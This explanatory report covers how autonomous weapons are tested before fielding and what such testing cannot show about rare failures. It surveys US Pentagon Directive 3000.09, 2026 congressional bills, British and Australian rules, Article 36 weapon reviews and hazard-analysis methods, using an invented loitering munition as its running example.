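# Testing autonomous weapons before use, and what testing cannot show about rare failures

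## Autonomous weapons and how weapons are tested

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can find and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Several armed forces have had such weapons for decades, mostly guns and missiles that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a crew could react. Some newer designs use software trained on examples to recognise vehicles or people, and they may fly or drive far from whoever launched them. Often nobody can then correct a mistake as it happens, so most of the evidence that the weapon will behave acceptably has to come from testing before its first use in war. Engineers, lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much such testing can show, especially about very rare failures.

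### Who selects the target

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a US Department of Defense policy directive, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying a particular object or group of objects for attack. Israel's Harpy fits the definition because its crew doesn't choose which radar it attacks. The crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy radars, and it circles there until it detects a type of radar signal stored in its memory, then dives on the source.

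A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has picked. For example, the gunner of a Javelin, an American shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, locks the missile's heat-sensing seeker onto a tank and fires, and the missile then steers itself to the tank. Under the directive, software in a semi-autonomous weapon may also find and rank possible targets and time the shot, as long as a person chooses what to hit.

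An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person watches and can stop. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships, can detect, track and fire on an incoming missile with no further input, but a sailor at a console can halt it. The department counts weapons like this as autonomous because they fire unless somebody intervenes. How much the supervision helps depends on whether the sailor has time to see that something is wrong.

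Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on how precisely the operator has specified the target. The department counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a "specific target group", but not a particular model of tank. An operator who sends a missile after the column now crossing a certain bridge has selected the target, but if the operator sends it after any tank of that model in the valley, the software makes the selection.

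This wording may change. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, in Arms Control Today, reports that a memorandum President Trump signed on June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should cover the software that merges sensor feeds and selects targets, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours an update over a fresh start. The definition matters for testing because the directive exempts anything that is not a weapon system, so a wider definition would presumably bring targeting software under the directive's test rules.

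### A hypothetical loitering munition

A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target, then dives on it and explodes. The example here is designed to destroy air-defence vehicles, the trucks and tracked carriers that hold anti-aircraft missiles and their radars. The weapon and all its numbers are invented, but its parts are ordinary.

It carries a daylight camera, a thermal camera and a satellite-navigation receiver, with motion sensors as a backup if the satellite signal drops out. The pictures go to a classifier, a neural network that sorts objects into kinds. Its developers collected many thousands of labelled pictures of vehicles, and a training procedure adjusted the network's internal numbers until its output matched the labels. They did not write rules such as "launch tubes on a tracked chassis". For each object in view, the network produces a score between 0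 and 1. A higher score means a closer resemblance to the air-defence vehicles in the training pictures. Engineers cannot tell from the internal numbers what score a new kind of scene will get, so they have to run the network on that scene to find the score.

Before launch, the commander sets a search area of 10 kilometres by 10 kilometres and a time limit of 40 minutes. The munition dives when an object's score stays above 0.95 for three seconds. It aborts the dive if the score falls below 0.95, if the dive would carry it outside the search area, or if the 40 minutes run out. It then flies to a patch of empty ground that the commander has marked and destroys itself there. In the last two seconds of a dive, the munition is too low to abort.

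The munition has no radio link after launch. The commander has named a type of vehicle and an area but no particular vehicle, so the munition is an autonomous weapon under the directive's definition. The same munition would count as semi-autonomous if an analyst had found one battery of launchers on a satellite picture and the commander had sent the munition against that battery alone, with tactics meant to keep anything else out of its cameras' view. In that case, a person would have looked at the place before the attack.

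The figure of 0.95 is a compromise. If the developers raise it, the munition will strike fewer wrong objects but miss more real launchers. The department accepts a similar compromise in its definition of failure. Minimising failure there means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job, since a munition that never dived would be safe but useless. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, or unacceptable damage around a target they did mean to attack. Hitting a crane lorry because the classifier scored it as a launcher is an unintended engagement. Hitting a real launcher parked against the wall of a clinic may also be one.

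### What each kind of testing should show

Test and evaluation means running a system under chosen conditions and judging from the results how it will perform. Two pairs of terms classify this work, the first by the question testers ask and the second by when and how they test.

Verification checks whether a system meets its written specification. If the specification requires a munition to recognise nine out of ten air-defence vehicles in daylight from a height of 1,500 metres, testers park vehicles on a range, fly the munition over them many times and count how many it recognises. Validation checks whether the system and its specification suit the real use. If the enemy hides its launchers under trees by day and moves them at night, the munition could pass every daylight trial and still be useless against them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous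 Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes validation as an assessment against the operational need "in the most realistic environment achievable", though no test range can fully reproduce a war.

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the weapon. The contractor and government testers both do it, mainly to find faults while the design can still change. Under Pentagon policy it begins as early as the drafting of requirements, so that someone checks whether each requirement can be measured. Operational testing comes later, before the weapon is fielded, meaning made available for operational use and not only for trials and exercises. Typical soldiers, rather than the company's engineers, operate the weapon under conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange, often with other soldiers playing the enemy. The results should show whether a unit could accomplish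 its mission with the weapon and could store, maintain and launch it in the field.

For the munition, a developmental tester might want still air, a bare range and a single launcher, because a miss under those conditions suggests that the classifier was at fault. An operational tester would want rain, smoke, farm traffic and a tired crew. Developmental testing therefore supplies much of the evidence for verification, and operational testing much of the evidence for validation, though the division is not strict. The department is now trying to merge the stages into one continuous process, because developers may change an autonomous system's software weekly or even daily, and a test result applies only to the version tested.

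### What changes when the operator is gone

If the same munition had a video link and a pilot in a trailer 50 kilometres away, testers would check that the picture is clear, the controls respond and the warhead detonates, but not whether the pilot knows what a museum is. If the picture showed an old launcher with flat tyres behind a fence, beside a ticket booth and a row of coaches, the pilot would very probably not attack, although no manual mentions museums. Armed forces obtain this judgement by choosing and training people, and any adult already has much of it before training.

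Without the pilot, only the software can do that work. The hypothetical classifier would correctly give the museum piece a high score, because the vehicle is an air-defence vehicle. The munition would then dive at it, because the score stays high, the vehicle is inside the search area, and the time limit has not run out.

The Department of Defense's guidebook divides the operator's former work into the four stages of the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, a model of military decision-making. In the munition, the cameras observe. The classifier and the navigation software orient by turning pixels into a labelled object at a position on the map. The rule about scores and seconds decides, and the motors and control surfaces act. Testers have to examine each stage and then the whole loop, because small errors grow as they pass through it. A half-second delay in the video may be harmless on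 a test bench, but in a dive on a moving vehicle it can make the munition hit the spot the vehicle has just left, where somebody else may be standing. The department warns that a system can fail as a whole although every component works, and that testers can overrate a system when they feed each part clean, ideal inputs.

The absence of an operator matters most during orienting. How an autonomous system interprets its sensor readings depends on the model of the world, the settings and the mission plan that its developers and commanders gave it. A pilot can use a lifetime of unrelated knowledge to interpret what is on the screen, while the munition has a score for how closely an object resembles a launcher and a map with a box drawn on it.

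Testers also lose a clear standard for judging whether the weapon passes. The department lists incomplete, subjective or untestable requirements among the chief difficulties with autonomous systems. For example, "Hold fire if something looks wrong" is a reasonable order to give a person but nearly useless as a specification, because nobody can say in advance which flights would count as a pass. When a person watched for problems, nobody had to write down what those problems might be. The department concludes that responsibility for safety moves from the user towards the designer, the developer and the tester, although commanders and operators must still use the weapon with care and within the law.

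Software does not tire or panic, and testers can run it through the same simulated scene ten thousand times with small variations, which would be impractical with a human pilot. This teaches them a great deal about how it performs in the scenes they thought to include. But the department warns that the performance of opaque software and AI components in untested scenarios is unknown.

### Three ways to go wrong

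The Department of Defense directive lists many causes of failure, from coding errors to decoys. Some are human error, such as a commander typing in the wrong coordinates. Most of the others fall into three kinds, and testers have to deal with each kind differently.

Some failures happen because a component breaks. For example, a thermal camera might freeze and keep sending the same picture, so the munition dives at a spot that a vehicle left a minute ago. Coding errors also belong in this category, because they make the software do something its designers did not intend. A mistake in converting map coordinates, for instance, could shift the search area by a kilometre. Engineers have long experience with breakdowns. They can measure how often worn or badly made parts fail. Such faults usually occur in one munition and not in the next, and a second sensor or a self-check often catches them.

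A weapon can fail when its software works as designed in a situation nobody foresaw. For example, friendly troops might capture a launcher and tow it home through the search area. The camera works, the classifier identifies the launcher correctly, the software follows its rule, and the munition kills the soldiers in the towing truck. A confident wrong score is the same kind of failure. A crane lorry with its boom folded, seen in low sun, might score 0.97 as a launcher even though the hardware is intact and the code has no bug. Inspecting the hardware would reveal nothing, and every other munition with the same software would probably attack too. Testers can find such a failure before fielding only if they think of the situation or come across it by chance.

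An enemy can deceive the weapon. Soldiers can put up a plywood launcher with a heater inside, and the munition attacks it instead of a real launcher. Worse, they can broadcast false satellite-navigation signals, so that the munition's position is wrong by several kilometres and it searches over a town. Testers can try the tricks they know, but the enemy chooses which trick to use and repeats it if it works. A failure that came up once in a thousand test flights may therefore come up on every flight in the second week of a war.

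### Testing in the argument over a ban

Campaigners who want a treaty against autonomous weapons have long made two different objections. Some hold that no machine should decide to kill a person, however well it performs, and test results have no bearing on that. Others predict that the machines will kill the wrong people, which is a claim about performance. Defenders of the weapons can reply that they will measure how often a weapon errs, compare it with soldiers doing the same job, and field it only if it does well enough. That reply works only if tests can measure the error rate, so testing itself became part of the dispute. The same question came up in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Anthropic refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons, and its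 chief executive, Dario Amodei, granted that such weapons might prove critical for national defence but called today's most advanced AI systems "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The Pentagon is not publicly known to have put any such model in an autonomous weapon. An objection like Amodei's no longer applies once someone shows that the systems have become reliable enough, so it matters a great deal what evidence would show this and whether anyone could run enough tests to get it.

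## What military rules and the law of war require before fielding

Before an armed force fields an autonomous weapon, someone must decide whether the evidence is good enough. In the United States, that decision falls mainly to three senior officials under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense policy on autonomy in weapons. International law also requires a legal review of each new weapon and precautions in each attack. None of these rules sets a maximum failure rate. They use words like "sufficient", "acceptable" and "feasible", which leave officials a lot of room for judgment.

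### The tests that Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires "sufficient confidence" that an autonomous weapon will work as anticipated in realistic operational environments, against adversaries who adapt to it. The department must also be confident that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or will otherwise break off or refer back to an operator, and that it is robust enough to keep failures few and their consequences small. Training, doctrine and tactics count towards this confidence, as well as testing. If trials showed that the hypothetical munition mistakes crane lorries for launchers, the army could retrain the classifier, and could also order commanders to keep the munition away from ports and building sites.

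Tests must be realistic about the enemy as well as the weather. Testers have to account for "realistic and practicable countermeasures", so they would need to try the munition against smoke, camouflage nets, heated decoys and false navigation signals, but not against countermeasures that no likely enemy could afford. An adaptive adversary is harder to simulate. Trials with a fixed set of decoys show how the munition handles those decoys, but a real enemy would study the wrecks from the first week and build better decoys. Testers can simulate this more closely by letting the soldiers who play the enemy see each day's results and change their countermeasures overnight.

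The directive also requires "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which usually means behaviour that nobody designed and that arises when parts of a weapon, or several weapons, interact. Suppose two munitions search overlapping areas. The first destroys a launcher, and the fire heats a recovery lorry beside it until the lorry looks like a launcher with its engine running on the second munition's thermal camera. Each munition might have passed every trial on its own. Testers can fly munitions in pairs and watch for surprises, but they cannot list in advance the behaviours that nobody has anticipated, so it is hard to say when they have tested enough.

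For weapons that include AI, testers must check that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", so the check is only as demanding as those requirements. The directive makes an Under Secretary responsible for overseeing "concrete, testable requirements" for every part of a weapon that is not AI. For the AI, the corresponding task is to write testable requirements for putting the department's ethical principles into practice. One of those principles, reliability, calls for testing within "explicit, well-defined uses", but the instructions are still vaguer for the classifier, which is the part of the munition most likely to pick a wrong target. Testers must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data. This tests how fast the department can repair a fault, and it suggests that officials expect some faults to be discovered only in use.

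After initial operational testing, developers and testers must verify, validate and test every further change to the weapon, including software changes, to make sure that it has not weakened a critical safety feature. If a change gives the weapon a new operating state, such as a low-battery mode in which the munition shortens its search, testers may have to test how it behaves in that state. The department must also watch for changes in the operational environment, because a move to a new region, like new software, can invalidate earlier results. The director of operational test and evaluation, the Pentagon official who oversees testing under combat-like conditions, decides much of this case by case.

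These duties apply however the department buys the weapon, so even a cheap drone bought in a hurry needs testing. Commanders must use a weapon in a manner consistent with its testing and certification. If testers flew the munition only over desert, a commander who sends it over a harbour town is arguably breaking the directive. In principle, the tested conditions limit the weapon's use, provided that someone writes them down in a form a commander can apply.

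### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

Most new kinds of autonomous weapon need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US military officer, take part in both approvals. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them for the second.

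Before development, the officials examine the design and the plans for testing it. Among other things, they must verify that the way the weapon picks and attacks targets "accounts for risks to non-targets" and that a preliminary legal review is complete. Before fielding, they look at the results. By then, testers should have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and the department should have a system for noticing when changes in use or surroundings could cause failures. An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it.

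Several kinds of weapon skip these senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at objects and not at people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by firing at objects;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming them.

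The Phalanx gun on a warship belongs on this list of exempt weapons. The munition would too if an analyst had picked out one battery for it beforehand, but it ordinarily searches a box on the map with no radio link, so it needs both approvals. Exempt weapons must still be tested, but three of the Pentagon's most senior officials don't have to review the results.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the reviews. Separate rules still require testing and a legal review, but after a waiver nobody at that level has to confirm that the tests were good enough. An urgent wartime need is also when testers will have had the least time and the enemy's countermeasures will be newest.

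### How much failure is acceptable

The department defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not to the lowest possible risk. That definition doesn't settle ordinary choices. Suppose that raising the munition's threshold from 0.95 to 0.97 would halve its wrong dives but make it miss a further tenth of the real launchers. The weapon works at either setting, and the definition doesn't establish which one has an acceptable level of failure.

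The directive requires test plans to meet "a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", but it does not set a number. A drone that jams radios would need less evidence than one with a warhead, and a warhead for use over empty desert would need less than one for use near a town. It makes sense to test most where a mistake would do the most harm. But without a number, two careful officials could set standards that differ by a factor of ten and both comply with the directive.

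The directive requires the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. It gives no values for these thresholds, sets no date for establishing them and does not require anyone to publish them.

Designers must also follow Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's general method for system safety, which does include figures. It ranks each hazard by severity and probability. A hazard that could kill someone is "catastrophic", and one with a probability below one in a million is "improbable". A hazard that is both still counts as a medium risk, which a programme manager must formally accept. The standard does not use this method for software, on the ground that nobody can reliably estimate the probability that a software function will fail. It instead requires more analysis and testing as the possible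 harm grows and as the software gains control over the hazard. Software that can cause harm before anybody could intervene falls into the highest category of control. The standard therefore requires more analysis and testing of the classifier but sets no target probability of failure.

### Congress and the test office

All of this is department policy, which the department can change. President Trump ordered a rewrite in June 2026, and it was due at the start of September. Members of Congress have meanwhile tried to put parts of the 2023 text into law, where a later secretary could not simply drop them.

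*Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) points out that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through the annual defence bill. The act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, contains a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons that the Institute for Law & AI counts among the act's notable ones. The provision appears to require notice to Congress when the Pentagon grants one of these emergency waivers, but not to narrow the grounds for granting them.

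Several senators introduced their own bills in June 2026. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced on June 2, would require a senior official to determine in writing that testing, legal review and other steps are complete before an autonomous weapon goes into operation. The department would have to record the weapon's "known limitations, failure modes, and assumptions". It would also have to send Congress a summary of the testing 15 days before the first deployment, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The record of assumptions could be more useful than the official's determination. If the munition's file contained the sentence "assumes no cranes in the search area", a commander or an investigator could compare it with the place where the munition actually flew. But the bill is weaker than the directive on enemy action, because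 it requires tests under adversarial conditions only "where feasible".

Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 8 as S. 4697, goes into more detail on testing. It would write the directive's two reviews and most of its test requirements into law and add several more requirements. Tests would have to include "realistic civilian presence, activities, actions, and reactions". Pentagon guidance on testing would have to include red-team assessments, in which a team plays the enemy and tries to manipulate the weapon. The test office would keep a central record of incidents, failures and unintended behaviour. A defensive weapon would lose its exemption from senior review if its engagement zone included densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. The bill contains no waiver for urgent need. The department would have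 to immediately stop using any weapon already in use if the Secretary of Defense could not attest that it complied.

Even this bill sets no failure rate. It would have testers assess "risk margins" and officials verify that outcomes are "sufficiently accurate", which leaves the directive's question unanswered. The clause that may matter most for the munition would bar an uncrewed system that loses its communications link from attacking "individual targets, specific target groups, or general classes or specific types" that an operator has not already selected. One could read this as a ban on the munition, because nobody selected the individual launcher, or as permission, because the commander did select the type. It is also unclear whether the clause applies to a weapon that has no link by design and so never loses one.

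The Senate Armed Services Committee had its own text ready by June 10. It largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, according to Arms Control Today, and it includes much of *S. 4682* (2026), Senator Mark Kelly's bill on human judgment in the use of force. The committee's defence bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has one section on autonomous weapons policy and another on human oversight of the use of force. Arms Control Today says the text would make the directive's review process law and set criteria for verification, validation and testing. At least one of these criteria, that weapons must work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", repeats the directive almost word for word, so the bill would give that wording legal force without making it more exact.

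The committee's incident repository would record near misses as well as failures. If the munition gave a school bus a score above 0.95 for two seconds before the score fell, nobody would be hurt, but developers would learn about a dangerous weakness before it killed someone. The committee also wanted weapons to allow human supervision and to include ways of stopping an attack. The munition would have trouble meeting these conditions because it is out of contact after launch. But the senators also urged the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

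In early December it was still unclear whether this text would become law. On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a defence bill negotiated from its own June version and the one the House had passed in July. The announcement did not list what the negotiators had kept, so it does not show whether the test criteria or the incident repository remain. The bill itself, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on the test office's deputy directors and annual reports, on an alternative test pathway for some programmes, and on a "test and evaluation repository". Judging by the House Armed Services Committee's summary of its own draft, this is more likely a register of places where the armed forces could test weapons than the incident repository.

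Nearly every version of these rules relies on the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 so that a weapon's trials would be judged by people who were not developing or buying it. Under the directive, the office approves operational test plans for major programmes, sets standards for retesting, and judges whether the evidence gives "sufficient confidence" that failures are at a minimum. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support, arguing that much of its work duplicated work done elsewhere in the department. Arms Control Today reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The army, navy and air force would still run their own trials, but fewer outsiders would be left to notice gaps in them, such as a test range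 with no civilians on it. The Senate committee's text would also give the office new duties.

### British and Australian rules

Britain's main policy document is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers all military AI, from logistics software to weapons, so it contains less about attacking targets than the American directive does. It requires each major defence organisation to name a senior officer responsible for the ethical use of AI, and it sets requirements for the whole life of a system, including testing, verification and validation. Riskier systems need approval at a higher level. Like the American directive, it does not set an acceptable failure rate.

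The British approach differs more in the rules around JSP 936 than in JSP 936 itself. British defence projects have long had to produce a safety case, which argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. They must also reduce safety risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". In British law this means taking a precaution unless the sacrifice it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. An American official may stop once the risk is acceptable, but a British project team must also explain why it did not do the next test or add the next safeguard. For the choice between 0.95 and 0.97, the team would need to show that losing a tenth of the launchers was grossly disproportionate to the benefit of halving the wrong dives. It is less certain that this helps civilians in a war zone, since the principle grew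 out of workplace safety and mainly protects a country's own personnel and public.

In a 2019 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, Australia described its rules as a "system of control". It argued that people control a weapon through a series of steps, from design through testing, legal review, training and rules of engagement to the study of each attack afterwards. On this view, control does not depend on any single test. If trials leave doubt about how the munition behaves near towns, planners can prohibit its use there. But the later steps depend on the earlier ones. Planners can only exclude places they have reason to worry about, and testing is one of the main ways to identify them.

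### The Article 36 weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any state party that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" break the protocol or any other international law that binds that state. Roughly 175 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, Australia, Russia and China. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not, though American lawyers still review weapons under Pentagon policy dating from the 1970s. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that every state needs such reviews, because a state that never checks its weapons cannot know whether it is obeying the bans it has accepted.

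Commentary on the article, above all by the ICRC, limits the review to the weapon's "normal or expected use" as the state foresees it at the time. Reviewers do not have to imagine every possible abuse, since a soldier can shoot a prisoner with a lawful rifle. Defining the expected use is simple for a rifle, but for the munition it may decide the outcome of the review. The developer might describe the normal use as attacks on air-defence vehicles in open country, but if the enemy usually parks its launchers in villages, the expected use includes attacks there.

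Lawyers check the weapon against specific bans, such as those on chemical weapons and blinding lasers, and against the rule on unnecessary suffering. They must also ask whether it is indiscriminate by nature. Article 51 of the protocol forbids attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. With a rifle, the soldier chooses the target, so reviewers mainly need to know where the bullet goes and what it does. With the munition, the choice of target depends partly on the classifier. Whether a commander can direct the munition at military objectives therefore depends on how well the classifier performs, which lawyers cannot judge from drawings and a description of the warhead.

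A single overall accuracy figure is also not enough, because the risk depends on how many civilian vehicles the munition encounters. Suppose the classifier wrongly gives a qualifying score to one civilian vehicle in 10,000, with each error independent of the others. If the munition scans 20 civilian vehicles during its 40 minutes over a stretch of desert, the chance of at least one false target is about 0.2 per cent. If it scans 2,000 over a farming district at harvest time, the chance is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. A reviewer who saw only "99.99 per cent accurate" could not distinguish the two cases, and would also need to know whether anyone had measured the error rate on farm vehicles.

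The law sets no minimum accuracy, so it gives no basis for deciding whether 18 per cent is too much, and lawyers have accepted artillery and unguided bombs that often miss. Reviewers can, however, approve a weapon with limits on its use, for example only in areas with little civilian traffic. Such limits bring the legally expected use closer to the tested conditions, and setting them is probably the most useful thing a review can do for a weapon like the munition. Outsiders can seldom check the result. The protocol does not oblige states to publish their reviews, only a minority are known to have a regular procedure for them, and a weapon that learns or receives updates may no longer match the one the lawyers examined.

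### Precautions in each attack

An attack can still be unlawful even if the weapon has passed review. Under Article 57 of the same protocol, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or minimise harm to civilians. Most of this also binds states outside the protocol as customary law. Britain and many other states define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations.

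The commander who launches the munition cannot check the target directly, because at launch nobody knows which enemy launcher it will be, or whether there is one. The commander has to rely on indirect evidence. Reconnaissance may show that the area holds enemy air defences and few civilians, and test results may show how often the munition picks the wrong object in such an area. Without those results, the commander is trusting a machine with a judgment that the law assigns to a person. Test data therefore have a legal use long after the weapon enters service, but commanders cannot use them if they stay in the developer's files or reach the field as a single percentage.

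Article 57 also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. Lawyers disagree about how this applies to a weapon that nobody can recall. Some hold that the duty falls on people and extends only to what they can do, and they point out that armed forces have fired missiles without a recall link for decades. Others answer that choosing such a weapon is itself a decision the article covers. If a version with a radio link were available and the enemy was not jamming the frequency, choosing the version without one would be hard to defend. The missiles are also an imperfect precedent, because they usually fly for seconds or minutes towards a target somebody has already chosen, while the munition has 40 minutes in which a market can open.

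### What "reasonable" testing could mean

Suppose the same munition completes 500 realistic trial flights without a wrong dive. The American directive, the British rules and the law of war suggest four different ways of judging whether that is reasonable testing, but they give no single answer.

One approach is to ask whether the developers followed the prescribed procedure, which means running developmental and operational tests, including countermeasures, retesting after changes and obtaining the approvals. If they did, 500 flights may well be enough. The American system works much like this from day to day. This has advantages, because an auditor can check compliance, the rules bind the department before anything has gone wrong, and developers know in advance what to do. But a programme can complete every step badly. It can meet an easy design requirement, or use two plywood decoys to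 represent the enemy, and its paperwork will look much like a thorough programme's. The procedure therefore depends on the people who judge whether each step was serious, and the United States has been reducing their number.

A numerical threshold would be stricter. The department might demand, say, no more than one wrong strike in 10,000 flights, with a stated level of confidence. The 500 clean flights would fall far short of showing that. The advantage of a number is that officials have to commit themselves before they see the results, and everyone else can see what they were willing to accept. Civil aviation works partly this way. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to be less likely than about one in a billion per flight hour, but they do not apply such figures to software errors. For software they prescribe a development process, much as Military Standard 882E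 does. For weapons, a rate per flight means little without a description of the places, the bystanders and the enemy, and an enemy who finds a working decoy can change the rate in a week. Officials might also choose a threshold because the available tests can meet it.

Courts often judge a manufacturer by asking what a careful one would have done. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in which a precaution is due when its burden, B, is smaller than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Suppose another month of trials would cost $2 million and would reveal a fault that otherwise has a one in ten chance of killing 30 people. American transport regulators value each death prevented at about $13 million. At that figure, P × L is 0.1 × 30 × $13 million, or $39 million, which is more than the $2 million burden, so a careful developer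 runs the trials. The standard rises as testing gets cheaper, and an industry cannot excuse poor practice by showing that it is common. Hand had ruled in 1932 that tugboat owners were liable for not carrying radios, although few tugs had them. Of the four approaches, this is the closest to the duty of feasible precautions and to the British rule on reasonably practicable measures, which favours safety more strongly.

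The inputs to the Hand formula are hard to estimate. Nobody knows P, the probability of harm, for a fault that nobody has found, and the burden of a month's delay includes the pilots whom enemy air defences may shoot down in the meantime. Courts also tend to apply the formula after the harm, and they usually don't hear such claims about weapons. Since a Supreme Court decision of 1988, American contractors have largely escaped liability for design faults when the government approved reasonably precise specifications and the product met them. A foreign family whose lorry was hit by a munition would have little chance of getting a judge to consider what a careful developer would have done.

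The remaining approach compares the weapon with people. If trained crews attack the wrong vehicle in two missions out of 100 and the munition does so in one, it seems perverse to insist on the crews. Under this approach, critics cannot hold machines to a perfection that no soldier reaches, and defenders of the weapon must produce evidence. However, good figures for human error are scarce because armed forces often do not learn whom they hit. The result also depends on which people are used for the comparison. It is much easier for a weapon to outperform a tired gunner under fire than a drone pilot who can watch a site for an hour and call a lawyer.

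Average error rates can also hide differences in how errors are distributed. Human mistakes are scattered to some extent, and one crew may catch what another misses. Every munition carries the same classifier, so they may all make the same mistake. If the classifier's one per cent error rate comes largely from mistaking crane lorries for targets, a dozen munitions sent to a port could strike a dozen of them in an afternoon. A fair comparison would have to cover the worst places as well as the average mission, and test people and munitions on the same scenes. For the 500 flights, crews would have had to face those scenes too.

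## How an autonomous weapon is tested, step by step

The 500 trial flights would come near the end of a test programme. Testers would already have spent many months working with documents, stored pictures, simulators and laboratory benches, and much of what they knew about the munition would come from that work. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook explains how the stages of testing should fit together. Its guidance is not binding and covers ground robots and undersea vehicles as well as weapons, so the programme below is only one way of applying it to the munition.

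The guidebook's plan alternates between simulation and field exercises. A simulator can run a weapon through enormous numbers of situations, but only because its makers have simplified the world. Field exercises are realistic, but so slow and expensive that testers can stage only a few. Testers therefore run a large batch of simulated tests on one component, look for conditions where the outcome is in doubt, and stage a few of those in the field. If the field results disagree with the simulated ones, the fault is usually in the simulator, so testers repair it and run the batch again before adding the next component. The steps below follow the usual order, but a real programme would repeat them several times.

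### Requirements and four measures

Testers begin with the army's goal, such as "destroy the enemy's air-defence vehicles without harming civilians", and have to turn it into statements that a trial could prove false. The Department of Defense wants requirements to set out which decisions the weapon makes, what information those decisions require, how to judge them, and in what conditions the weapon must work.

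Engineers often make requirements contradict each other by adding detail. In the guidebook's example, a team writes that a robot arm must not touch objects and also that it must grasp a tool. The munition's engineers could easily make the same mistake by writing that it "shall not attack lorries", because many of the launchers it is meant to attack are lorries.

For the munition, four measures matter most:

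- **False attacks per hour of search:** dives at anything other than an air-defence vehicle, divided by the hours spent searching.
- **Missed targets:** the share of real air-defence vehicles that come into view without the munition diving at them.
- **Correct aborts:** among dives where a reason to abort arises in time, the share that the munition breaks off.
- **Calibration:** whether the classifier's scores match how often it is right. If 1,000 objects score about 0.95 and only 600 of them are launchers, the classifier is overconfident, and the threshold protects people less than the commander supposes.

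These measures miss some errors. The launcher in the museum is an air-defence vehicle, so a dive at it would not count as a false attack. Testers would need a separate count of attacks on real launchers that nobody should hit. Testing against a set of requirements also can't reveal what its writers forgot to include.

### Hazard analysis

Before anyone flies the munition, a team of engineers and operators works out how it could do harm. The Department of Defense recommends system-theoretic process analysis, a method that treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works. The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as civilian deaths. Then it draws a diagram of what controls what. The commander sets the area and time limit, the decision rule starts and stops dives, and the control surfaces steer.

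For each command in the diagram, the team considers four ways it could be unsafe. Take the command to abort a dive:

- The software might not give the command when the score falls.
- It might give the command when aborting is the more dangerous choice, and carry a live warhead over a village on the way to the self-destruct point.
- It might give the command too late, when the munition is too low to recover and hits whatever is in front of it.
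- It might hold the command too briefly, so that the munition pulls up for a moment and then resumes the dive.

Finally, the team looks for what could cause each of these, then lists the scenarios to test and the limits to build into the design.

The guidebook describes a case study by Bowers and Thomas (2023), in which a team applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. Although the aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. They found, for example, that the manoeuvre for handing control back to a human might not be safe. This is a single case, and nobody knows how many issues the team missed. The method doesn't produce probabilities, and its results depend heavily on who takes part.

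### Testing the classifier on pictures it has not seen

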